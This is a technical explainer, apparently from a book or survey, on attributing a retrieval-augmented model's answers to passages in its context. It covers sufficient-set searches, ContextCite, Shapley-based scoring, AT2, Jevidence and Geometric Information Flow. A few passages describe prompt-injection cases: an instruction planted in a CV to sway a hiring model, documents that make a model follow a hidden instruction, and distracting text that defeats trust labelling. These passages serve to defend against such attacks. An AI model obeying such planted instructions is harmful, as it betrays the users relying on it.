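The retriever can also reveal information about the confidential files. If they took some of the K places, the model writes the new answer from fewer documents, and a change in the confidential files could change how many are left. Searching again among only the permitted files would fix this. The choice of label can reveal information too, because it depends on how much the confidential files mattered to the original answer. Someone who sees that the system removed them can infer that they probably didn't matter much.

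The method works for trust as well as access. In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' examples, an assistant finds a command on an untrusted website, and a university's IT administrator later confirms it. The trusted page is now enough to produce the answer, so the answer counts as trusted. But the test gives the same result for a page that confirms a command and one that quotes it as a warning, if the model repeats the command either way. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from finding a trusted set, which makes the assistant less useful but not less safe.

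With two labels, the procedure takes three runs: one to write the answer, one to score it without the confidential documents, and one to write it again. Scoring takes less computation if the program puts the most restricted documents at the end of the prompt, because the shorter prompt is then the beginning of the longer one and the program can reuse its stored calculations.

If Ana already knows that the draft is for Chloe, she can restrict the retrieval instead. The search is more useful when nobody knows yet who will need the answer. For example, people forward emails, and a company may reuse a stored answer when someone else asks the same question.

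### Results with Llama 2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 70 billion weights, which Meta released in 2023. Current models are much stronger. The hardest test used the invented personal records, with 14 documents per question. Each document had a different label, so the search had to find the minimal source sets themselves. The table shows how often each method found exactly the right collection of sets.

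| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Search with documents in the prompt | 85.94% | 85.94% |
| Search with a nearest-neighbour model | 53.12% | 57.81% |
| Introspection | 1.59% | 12.70% |

The nearest-neighbour version uses less compute, since the documents affect only the lookup and the language model needs just one extra run. Introspection means showing the model one worked example, then asking it which documents influenced the answer. The smaller model got one of 63 questions right. Siddiqui and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound, because a better prompt might help.

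Newer models do better on an easier version of this task, in which they have to name only one sufficient set, not necessarily a minimal one. The Llama 2 models had to name every minimal set. Lin and colleagues asked models to list the sentences behind an answer and checked whether those sentences were enough to reproduce it. On average across five datasets, the listed sentences were enough 65% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 74% for GPT-4o, both OpenAI models from 2024.

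The search's 85.94% is 55 questions out of 64, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 92%. That figure also depends on an extra filter, and drops to about 81% without it. The filter is needed because the invented records all have the same format, so even an irrelevant record helps the model predict what the answer will look like, and the search kept some unnecessary records as a result. The filter estimates how much each label contributes on average and rejects any set that includes a label with a low score. Siddiqui and colleagues seem to have tuned the filter and λ on the same 64 questions, so new questions would probably give somewhat worse results.

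Because the two models scored equally, Siddiqui and colleagues suggested using a small model to trace a larger model's answers. This would save money, but a set of documents that is sufficient for the small model may not be for the large one, so the large model should write the final answer from the reduced context.

Results on news were weaker. The researchers paired 240 articles with less trustworthy ones on similar topics and had GPT-4 write 3,465 questions. For 647 of these, the model didn't need the less trustworthy article. The search dropped it in 57% of those cases with the 7B model and 39% with the 70B model. When the search dropped a less trustworthy article, it was wrong to do so 23% and 19% of the time, respectively. These figures assume that the retriever always found the right articles. With an ordinary retriever, the 7B model's success rate fell to 50% and its error rate rose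 to 30%.

With the 7B model, the search gave exactly the right label for about 75% of all the questions. A system that never dropped an article would have done better, since it would have been right on the other 2,818 questions, or 81%. The search is still useful because it removes an unnecessary restriction from some answers, and writing those answers again makes its mistakes less dangerous.

The last test used 40 conversations in which an agent searched the web, emails or a calendar and got two results, one of them untrusted. In 20 of these conversations, the agent could answer without the untrusted result. When tracing the models' own answers, the search method identified 19 of the 20 with the 70B model and 17 with the 7B model. Introspection identified 16 with the 70B model and 9 with the 7B model. It wrongly dropped a needed result twice with the 70B model and once with the 7B model.

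This test also scored the rewritten answers from 0 to 1 on how closely their wording matched a reference answer. Leaving out the untrusted result changed the average score by no more than 0.025 when the agent didn't need that result, but lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.34 when it did.

### Choosing the tolerance

The search keeps documents that make almost no difference if λ is too low, and accepts contexts that lack part of the answer if λ is too high. On the invented records, both extremes sharply reduced the share of exact matches, though low values reduced it less for the 70B model.

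The same λ can allow very different changes in token probability. If the perplexity rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the average token probability falls from 0.91 to 0.77. An equal rise from 5.0 to 5.2 lowers the average only from 0.200 to 0.192. A fixed λ is therefore stricter for answers with higher perplexity, which probably helps explain why news articles needed a higher value than the short records. A company could use planted cases to choose a separate value for each kind of request.

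λ can also be left open. The program can start from the label that Ana needs and report how much utility the answer would lose, and she can decide whether the loss is acceptable.

### Removing or adding text piece by piece

To check the launch date, Ana needs a few sentences rather than a group of files with the same label. Greedy removal takes out one sentence at a time, leaves it out if the answer stays the same, and continues until every remaining sentence is necessary. Programmers have long used a faster version, called delta debugging, to shorten inputs that crash a program. As *SkillReducer* (2026) describes it, the algorithm splits the input in half, tests whether either half is enough, and keeps discarding unnecessary parts. *SkillReducer* uses it to shorten the descriptions that help an agent choose the right skill, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to reduce the number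 of examples in a prompt.

Lin and colleagues found that removing single sentences from scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. Their method, BLIP, therefore starts with greedy addition. It cuts the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds one block at a time until the model gives an equivalent answer.

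If the first k blocks are enough, the model has to read

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 blocks

For k = 3 this is 6 blocks, less than a third of the full text. For k = 12 it is 78, almost four times the full text. A binary search processes less text when k is large. It tries the top half of the ranking and then moves up or down, so it needs at most five runs for 20 blocks. The two methods process about the same amount of text at around eight blocks, so BLIP adds blocks up to that point and then switches to binary search.

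BLIP next removes sentences from the blocks it has kept. It starts at the end and tries to remove one sentence, then two, then four, doubling the number until the answer changes, and then goes back to one. On five sets of questions, the whole process, not counting the ranking, cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds. The final sets contained 3% to 11% of the text.

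BLIP keeps only sets that reproduce the answer, but these can still be poor evidence for it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, someone asks when a paper came out, and the year appears both in the paper's own publication details and in its reference list, next to a different paper. Either passage leads the model to the right year, but only the publication details support it. BLIP can therefore look for several minimal sets and let a person choose. Finding up to five sets instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of answering the original question.

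### Sets that work by luck

A small context can also produce the right answer because it contains no other value the model could give. In one of Allchin's tasks, one record points to a second, which points to a third that contains the value. When Allchin hid the first two records, the models often copied the only value left in the context. The third record alone then passes as a source set, although nothing in it shows that its value is the one the question asks for. Having the model write the answer again doesn't reveal the problem, because it copies the same value.

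A stricter definition can exclude such sets. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) define a retention rule, which requires the result to stay the same whichever other retrieved documents are present. The last record would usually fail this test, because the model could output a different value if another record supplied one.

In their medical example, an assistant retrieves five documents and plays down a Long COVID treatment that doctors know is useful. The answer is wrong whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present, but neither reliably causes the error without the other. An editor would therefore know to check both. Testing the documents one at a time could show that removing either 2 or 4 corrects the answer, but not that the two together are enough to cause the error whatever else the assistant retrieves.

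Rorseth and colleagues also search for omission rules, which name documents whose absence always leads to a certain result. An ordinary counterfactual explanation makes a weaker claim, that removing certain documents changes this answer. If removing other documents as well could restore the original answer, the counterfactual would still be true but the omission rule would fail.

To find retention rules, the program starts with all the documents and works down, testing a set only if every set made by adding one document to it has passed. For 50 questions with ten documents each, this took an average of about 500 runs of GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, per question, out of a possible 1,024. Finding omission rules took about 250. Each question required facts from two documents, and only 256 subsets contain both. Finding retention rules took more runs than that because the model often guessed the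 answer without having both documents, which left more sets to test.

Rorseth and colleagues consider ten documents a practical limit unless the program groups them. In a scenario with 50 documents, a safety researcher looks for a combination that makes a model follow a hidden instruction. The program divides the documents into two groups of 25, splits the groups that matter, and discards the rest. It finds the two responsible documents in at most 78 runs of the model. This works when only a few documents matter, but if many do, the program can discard very little.

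### Cost and errors

The table compares the searches for 14 documents, leaving out the runs that write the original and final answers.

| Search | Tests | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset | 16,384 | Accepts sets that work by luck |
| Removing one document at a time | 14 to 105 | May stop at a set that contains a smaller source set |
| Adding documents in ranked order | 1 to 14 | Keeps irrelevant documents that rank highly |
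| By label, with two labels | 1 | Keeps every document that the label allows |
| By label, with a different label for each document | up to 16,383 | Misses a set if the larger sets leading to it fail |
| Retention rules | up to 16,384 | Rejects a useful set if any added document spoils it |

Removal can take 105 tests because removing one document may allow the program to remove another that it previously had to keep. In the worst case, each pass removes only one document, so the passes take 14 + 13 + … + 1 tests.

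Ana can combine two of these searches. She first searches by label for a version of the draft that Chloe may read, and the model writes it. She then uses greedy removal to look for the sentences behind the launch date, using the new draft and only the documents that went into it. Any sentences she finds come from files that Chloe may open, so Ana can send her the evidence with the draft.

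## Scoring each passage by removing parts of the context

A search for a sufficient set gives Ana a few sentences that are enough to produce the launch date, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. Other methods give every passage an attribution score, so Ana can read the passages in order of influence and decide later where to stop. Like the search, most of these methods remove text and run the model again. They differ in which text they remove and how they divide the effect among the passages.

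### Leave-one-out and AttriBoT

Leave-one-out ablation scores each passage by its removal drop, the fall in the log-probability of the response when the program removes only that passage. For n passages this takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one for each removal. Each run takes less compute than writing an answer, because the response is fixed and the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in a single pass. But if the context has 100 sentences and each is scored as its own passage, the model still reads 10,000 sentences in total.

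*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. One is to reuse the stored calculations for the text before each removed sentence, which saves about half the computation without changing the scores.

AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first and then score single sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents. If the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs and the program keeps two, the removal runs cover 10 × 90 sentences in the first round and 20 × 19 in the second, for a total of 1,280 instead of 9,900.

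Another way to save computation is to have a smaller model of the same family estimate how likely the large model's answer is with and without each passage. An 8-billion-weight model does this with about a ninth of the computation that a 70-billion-weight one needs. A more cautious version discards the half of the passages that the small model scores lowest, then scores the rest with the large model. This kept 90% of the important passages. Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that scoring an answer takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it.

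The shortcuts don't help with duplicates. If two paragraphs both give the launch date, the first round may discard both. If the two copies are in the same paragraph, the first round will probably keep that paragraph, but each sentence will then score close to zero.

### ContextCite: fitting a line to random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, removes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

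1. The program goes through the context and keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability.
2. The model computes the probability p of the original answer given the sentences that are left.
3. The program converts p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. It repeats these steps, usually 32 to 256 times, and fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from the sentences present.
5. The weight of each sentence in the formula is its score.

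The conversion in step 3 is useful because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while a linear formula can give any number. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 have logits of −4.6, 0 and 4.6. For d sentences, the formula is

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the sentence raises the logit.

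In the example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the program made only 32 removals. Ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many formulas would fit them perfectly. ContextCite uses a variant called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of the small ones to exactly zero. This suits the problem because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In the example, the effect of removing both influential sentences was about equal to the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula predicted the results well.

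The number of removals needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences in the context and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences therefore adds only about 15% more removals, while doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried scoring single words, but those scores predicted the effects of removals less well. A statement can depend on many words, and the effect of one word depends more on the others than the effect of one sentence does.

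The runs are independent, so they can all happen at the same time. The same 32 runs also work for every statement in an answer, because the program can record each statement's probability separately.

### ContextCite's results

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on two small models of the time, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, a set of news articles to summarise, and TyDi QA, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. They compared it with leave-one-out and with three cheaper scores:

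- how much attention the model paid to each sentence while writing
- how sensitive the answer's probability was to small changes in the sentence's representation (the gradient)
- how similar the sentence was in meaning to the answer

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods tested, and more removals improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again outperformed the other methods.

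By definition, leave-one-out does best on the test of finding the single most influential sentence, but ContextCite needs fewer runs. The TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out took about five times as many runs as ContextCite.

Trinh and colleagues later tested newer models too. The table gives their linear datamodeling scores, which measure how well a method's scores predict how random removals rank by effect. TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations.

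| Method | Llama 3 8B, TyDi QA | Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B, TyDi QA | Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

This measure favours ContextCite, but AttriBoT nearly matched it on the larger model. With Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, removing AttriBoT's top passage lowered the log-probability by 39 on average, compared with 64 for ContextCite's. Exact leave-one-out would have found the largest drop every time, so AttriBoT seems to have missed it fairly often, possibly because of its shortcuts. With Qwen3-8B, however, AttriBoT's top passage produced the larger drop, 100 compared with 62 for ContextCite's.

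ContextCite did less well when documents overlapped. In the planted-answer test from *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu and colleagues found that ContextCite's top documents covered 10.5 percentage points more of the answers than a random ranking did, compared with 14.4 for leave-one-out. Users can check for this kind of problem by leaving a few removals out when fitting ContextCite's formula, then testing whether it predicts the results of those removals.

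### Dividing the credit between duplicates

Suppose the sentence about May has a log-probability of −1.5 if the model has the minutes, the forwarded message with the same news, or both, and −8.5 if it has neither. Leave-one-out gives each file a score of zero, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 7.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by adding the files one at a time in every possible order. Each file's score is the average change at the moment the program adds it:

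- If the minutes come first, they raise the log-probability by 7 and the message then adds 0.
- If the message comes first, it adds 7 and the minutes add 0.

Each file therefore scores 3.5, and the scores add up to 7. The budget, which doesn't mention the launch date, adds nothing in any order and scores zero. In general, if U(S) is the value of having the set S of files, the Shapley value of file i is

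φᵢ = average over all orders of [U(files before i, and i) − U(files before i)]

This is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, files with the same effect get the same score, a file that never changes anything gets zero, and when two value functions are added, each file's score is the sum of its scores under the two. Leave-one-out meets all but the first.

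ContextCite also gives two duplicates some credit. With enough removals, and ignoring the LASSO penalty, a sentence's weight is close to the average effect of adding it to a random half of the others. The other copy is missing half the time, so each of the two files again gets about 3.5. With five copies, the other four are all missing only one time in 16. Each copy then gets about 0.4, compared with a Shapley value of 1.4, and LASSO may reduce the 0.4 to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information, as they do here.

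Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the documents, which takes 1,024 runs for ten documents. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets by fitting a linear formula, much as ContextCite does, but it gives more weight to contexts that are nearly full or nearly empty. With 98 sentences, the contexts containing a single sentence have about 25 times the total weight of those containing 49. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all the removals equally was better at identifying influential sentences, especially with few runs.

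Randl and colleagues got the opposite result with five short documents per question. Methods based on Shapley values did much better than ContextCite, and so did LIME, an older method closely related to it. The researchers think ContextCite did worse because it scored the response as a whole, while the others scored each token separately. Since LIME did about as well as the Shapley methods, the choice of weights probably wasn't the reason.

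They also improved Kernel SHAP without adding any runs of the model. Their version repeatedly draws smaller samples from the results it already has, estimates the Shapley values from each sample and averages the estimates. With five documents, they could compute the exact values from all 32 subsets, and the averaged estimates were closer to those values than ordinary Kernel SHAP's estimates were. For ten documents, their method runs the model 100 times.

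### Scoring key points instead of re-running the model

In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want AI search engines to pay websites according to how much each contributes to an answer. The direct approach would be to write a new answer from every subset of the retrieved pages, have a language model grade each one, and compute Shapley values from the grades. Six pages would require 64 answers. The grades are also unreliable. In one case, two answers that meant the same to a human reader got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

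MaxShapley keeps the original answer and never runs the search engine's model again. A separate language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. The value of a set S of pages is

U(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (the highest vᵢⱼ of any page i in S)

where vᵢⱼ is page i's support for point j and wⱼ is the importance of that point. Patel and colleagues gave all points equal weight in their tests.

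Because only the highest-scoring page counts for each point, the exact Shapley values are easy to compute. If the minutes support the point about May with a score of 1 and the message supports it with 0.6, they split the first 0.6 equally and the minutes get the remaining 0.4. This gives the minutes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the message 0.3. The program repeats this for each key point and adds up the weighted results.

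The method also works with commercial models whose probabilities users can't see. Patel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 295 questions with six pages each, after labelling the relevant pages by hand. On one of the three sets, MuSiQUE, they measured the overlap between the top-ranked pages and the labelled ones as the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.88, and MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the full Shapley calculation. Kernel SHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do about as well. In a small test with another model, the overlap was 0.12 higher when the relevant pages came first, so the researchers shuffled the pages before each call.

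MaxShapley's scores measure support, so they are corroborative. A page that agrees with the answer gets credit even if the search engine's model didn't use it, and a page that the model misinterpreted gets none. This may be acceptable for paying websites, but Ana couldn't use the scores to find out whether her draft depends on the confidential budget. Taking the highest score also fails when two pages support a point only in combination. If one page says that the launch is two weeks after the trade fair and another gives the date of the fair, neither supports the launch date on its own.

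### How many runs are enough

Leave-one-out normally takes one run per passage, so longer contexts take more runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that this isn't always necessary. Under a condition called stability, their algorithm has a 99% chance of estimating every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, and the number of runs it takes is at most proportional to

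√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This formula doesn't include the number of passages, so making the context ten times as long doesn't change the limit on the number of runs. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the limit.

The algorithm gives each passage a dial that goes from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). To set a dial in between, it partly blocks the model's attention to that passage. The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of all the dials, and a Taylor expansion splits this function into linear terms, quadratic terms and so on. Let Tᵣ be the coefficients of degree r, and ‖Tᵣ‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

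‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) doesn't depend on the number of passages. In other words, the higher-degree terms have to shrink very quickly.

Backpropagation, the calculation that developers use to adjust a model's weights in training, gives all the linear terms exactly. To estimate the higher-order terms, the algorithm turns all the dials together in random directions and measures how the gradient changes. For the passages with the least certain estimates, it then computes exact scores by removing each one. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of measurements can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

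That constant factor is large in the proof. For an ε of 0.01, the proof's settings require more than 40,000 runs, and each takes more computation than an ordinary run. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee any savings in computation for a context of a few hundred sentences, though far fewer runs may be enough in practice. The algorithm also needs access to the model's weights. Even with perfect estimates, duplicates would still score zero, because the algorithm estimates the same quantity as leave-one-out.

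The paper's small experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short texts, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers scored that text exactly and applied the algorithm to the other eleven. The coefficients shrank with each of the first four degrees, which is consistent with stability but doesn't show that larger models with long contexts are stable.

### When the model already knows the answer

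A passage can also score close to zero because the model learned its content in training. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and correctly named his party. The highest-scoring sentence in the article scored 0.039, meaning it raised the odds of the answer by only about 4%. For a sentence in a summary of a news story, the top score was 34.3. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or the article may have mentioned it several times, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

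Ana can often distinguish these cases by running the model once more without any documents. If the answer is still almost as likely, the model probably learned it during training. If the answer becomes much less likely even though every passage scored close to zero, several passages probably contain the same information.

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on texts about cybersecurity to teach them new facts, and compared the attribution scores before and after fine-tuning. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the context contained three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts that the models hadn't been trained on.

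After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM were generally lower, as one would expect if the models relied less on the context, and the passages' order changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so agreement was sometimes barely above chance. TracLLM had often been best at finding passages that helped the original model answer correctly, but its agreement was only 0.34 to 0.37.

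Knowledge may not explain all of this, because fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of the change comes from the new facts. TokenShapley's scores changed little after fine-tuning, but its rankings still agreed only moderately, at 0.42 to 0.46.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify the passages that came from the fine-tuning texts. They used questions that the models had learned to answer, and generally treated a low score as a sign that the model already knew what the passage said. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't surprising, since a passage also gets a low score if it is irrelevant or duplicates another.

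### Turning scores into a list of sources

Listing sources requires choosing a cutoff for the scores. Under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' factor-of-two rule, a sentence whose removal makes the output less likely counts as relevant if its leave-one-out score is at least 0.69. In *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues use a statistical test to pick out unusually high scores, so the cutoff depends on the other passages' scores.

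Randl and colleagues set negative scores aside, divide each remaining score by the total of the remaining scores, and keep the documents with more than 1.5 times an equal share. For ten documents, the cutoff is 15%. Irrelevant documents average around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the cutoff is about one standard deviation above their average.

A cutoff should also depend on the number of documents. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of documents reduced the share that counted as used by about 38%, though the figure varied with how much the documents overlapped. For k documents, their system uses a cutoff of

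0.555 × k^(−0.633)

of the total score. This is 28% for three documents, 13% for ten and 7% for 24.

Cutoffs based on shares can mislead when all the scores are tiny. The highest-scoring sentence about Askin had about three quarters of the total positive score, so it would pass either of these two tests, although removing it would hardly have changed the answer. It is safer to require a minimum absolute score as well.

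Even a sensible cutoff can produce a list that isn't sufficient. In the example of four documents about two people, A covers person 1, D covers person 2, and B and C together also cover person 2. With the same log-probabilities as before, the Shapley values are 30 for A, 10 for B, 5 for C and 15 for D, so A's share is 50% and D's is 25%. With four documents, Randl and colleagues' rule requires a share above 37.5%, so it would report only A, and the list would have no document covering person 2.

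Greedily adding passages in order of score avoids this. Here the program adds A and then D, and stops because the original answer is now about as likely as with the full context. Checking for sufficiency matters because the highest-scored passages are often not enough. In Trinh and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the improvement in accuracy that the full context gave, and its top three recovered 78%.

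The list also needs checking because different situations can produce the same scores. The minutes and the message, which are duplicates, each have a Shapley value of 3.5. Suppose instead that the sentence about May depends on both the page with the date of the trade fair and the page that puts the launch two weeks later. With both pages, its log-probability is −1.5, and with one or neither, it is −8.5. Each page again has a Shapley value of 3.5, but now Ana needs both. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases because it gives each duplicate zero and each of the two pages 7. However, the two 7s add up to twice the total effect, so they can't be shares of the credit.

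Some passages make the answer less likely. In the example of the three messages about the launch, a set of messages is worth 1 if the assistant would write May from it and 0 otherwise. The final decision has a Shapley value of 5/6, the oldest message 1/3, and the message saying "we're keeping March" −1/6. A list of sources can leave out the message about March, but Ana may want to see it because it shows that the date was in dispute.

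Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The second sentence may therefore get a high score for a statement about the trips, even though it doesn't mention San Francisco. It belongs among the reported sources because readers can't tell from the third sentence alone who "he" is.

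A program that adds passages in order of score may also add several copies of the same fact before it reaches a different fact that the answer needs. Once the list is sufficient, the program should use greedy removal to take out the extra copies.

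## Reading attention and gradients inside the model

Scoring passages by removing them can take hundreds of extra runs. Several methods instead look for sources in the attention weights and gradients from a single run, which are millions of numbers that reflect how the model combined its inputs.

### What attention and gradients measure

Inside a model, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. It starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token on its own. Most of the model's calculations treat each position separately, and attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted average,

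o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_t v_t

where aᵢ is the weight on position i and vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from position i. When the assistant is about to write "May", one head might put 60% of its weight on the minutes, while another puts nearly all of its weight on the first token of the prompt, as many heads do whatever the text contains. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so every token it writes comes with 1,152 sets of weights.

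A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. If increasing one number in an embedding by 0.01 raises the log-probability of "May" by 0.02, the gradient for that number is 2. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the embeddings. But a gradient describes only tiny changes, and deleting a passage is a large change. Liaw and colleagues warn that extrapolating from gradients can underestimate the effect of a deletion.

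### From gradients to trained attention weights

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used gradients to add citations to answers. Their method, MIRAGE, first finds the words that depend on the documents. At each word of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between two distributions. In "The launch has moved to May", the word "May" would probably stand out and "to" wouldn't. The program then finds the word that the model would have written without the documents, say "June", and computes the gradient of

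p(May) − p(June)

for every token in the documents. A token's score is the length of its gradient vector. The documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5%, become the citations for "May".

On 1,144 test examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time when Qi and colleagues tuned a cutoff on labelled examples, and 83.4% without that tuning. An entailment model with 11 billion weights reached 84.2% when they machine-translated everything into English, and 68.0% without translation. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures don't measure whether MIRAGE finds the documents that caused the answer.

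Attention is cheaper than gradients, because the model computes it anyway. But heads do different jobs, and adding up all their weights mixes informative heads with uninformative ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore train a method called AT2 to decide how much each head should count. A passage's score is

w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_H A_H

where A_h is the attention that head h gives the passage while the model writes the statement. To choose the weights w, the program removes passages from many training examples, measures the effects and fits the weights that predict them best. Scoring a new answer then requires no removals, and the results were about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of features to estimate which regions of an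 image a model's reasoning depends on.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts AT2 to System One models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. These models are so fast that dozens of extra runs would defeat their purpose. For 44,747 training questions, Jevidence removes one sentence or table row at a time and records how much the probability of the model's chosen answer falls. It then learns to predict these falls from how strongly the last few positions of the prompt attend to each sentence or row. Jevidence adds 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes, and leave-one-out is 33 to 36 times slower.

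Cheng and colleagues tested Jevidence on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. Although Jevidence was trained only on leave-one-out scores, its top-ranked item matched the marked evidence more often than leave-one-out's did on 20 of 24 models. The two methods roughly tied on questions where removing a single item could change the prediction a lot. Jevidence did better on the rest, such as questions with duplicated evidence and questions that the model could answer without the document. A likely reason is that training selects attention heads that usually attend to relevant text, and those heads still attend to it when there is a second copy and removing one barely changes the prediction.

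Jevidence can also find the marked evidence when the model's answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues count this as a strength because they want evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. Suppose a model reports a company's 2024 revenue but takes the figure from the 2023 row. Jevidence may well point to the 2024 row, which helps someone check the answer, but someone tracing the mistake needs the 2023 row. Jevidence's scores are therefore closer to corroborative attribution, even though they come from a model's internals and from training on removals.

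### Geometric Information Flow

These scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to know how large a score has to be before it matters. Štorek and colleagues measure influence in bits, using Geometric Information Flow (GIF). In their hiring example, GIF attributed 82 bits to the instruction planted in a CV, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

The definition starts by adding random noise U to the embeddings of one passage while the rest of the prompt stays the same. Each number receives independent Gaussian noise with variance τ. The noise changes the probabilities of the next token Y, so someone who sees Y learns a little about U. The flow from the passage is the mutual information between the two:

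I(U; Y) = average over U of KL(p_U ‖ p̄)

Here p_U is the next-token distribution with noise U, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over all possible noise.

Computing p̄ exactly would be far too expensive, so GIF uses a bound that depends only on gradients at the actual prompt. Let p be the next-token distribution without noise. For a small disturbance u,

KL(p_u ‖ p) ≈ ½ uᵀMu, with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

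The matrix J turns a change in the passage's embeddings into a change in the model's final hidden vector, W turns that into changes in the tokens' scores, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ accounts for how much those changes affect the probabilities. Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)

where Id is the identity matrix and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets weaker.

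For example, suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and the passage's embedding is a single number. Suppose also that raising this number by 1 raises the score of "yes" by 2 relative to "no". Then M = 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". If p is 0.5, M is 1, and noise with a variance of 0.1 gives a bound of ½ log₂(1.1), or about 0.07 bits. If p is 0.999, the bound is only about 0.0003 bits, even though the passage affects the scores just as much.

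The proof has three steps. Replacing p̄ by p can only increase the average divergence, because p̄ is the reference distribution that minimizes it. For weak noise, the average divergence from p is τ/2 times the trace of M, plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The determinant formula differs from τ/2 times the trace of M by at most a term proportional to τ².

Štorek and colleagues checked this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The proof assumes that the model's hidden vector responds almost linearly to small disturbances around the prompt. The check doesn't cover the software or show that a particular model meets this assumption at a particular noise level. The bound also applies only to weak noise, so it doesn't limit the effect of replacing or deleting the passage.

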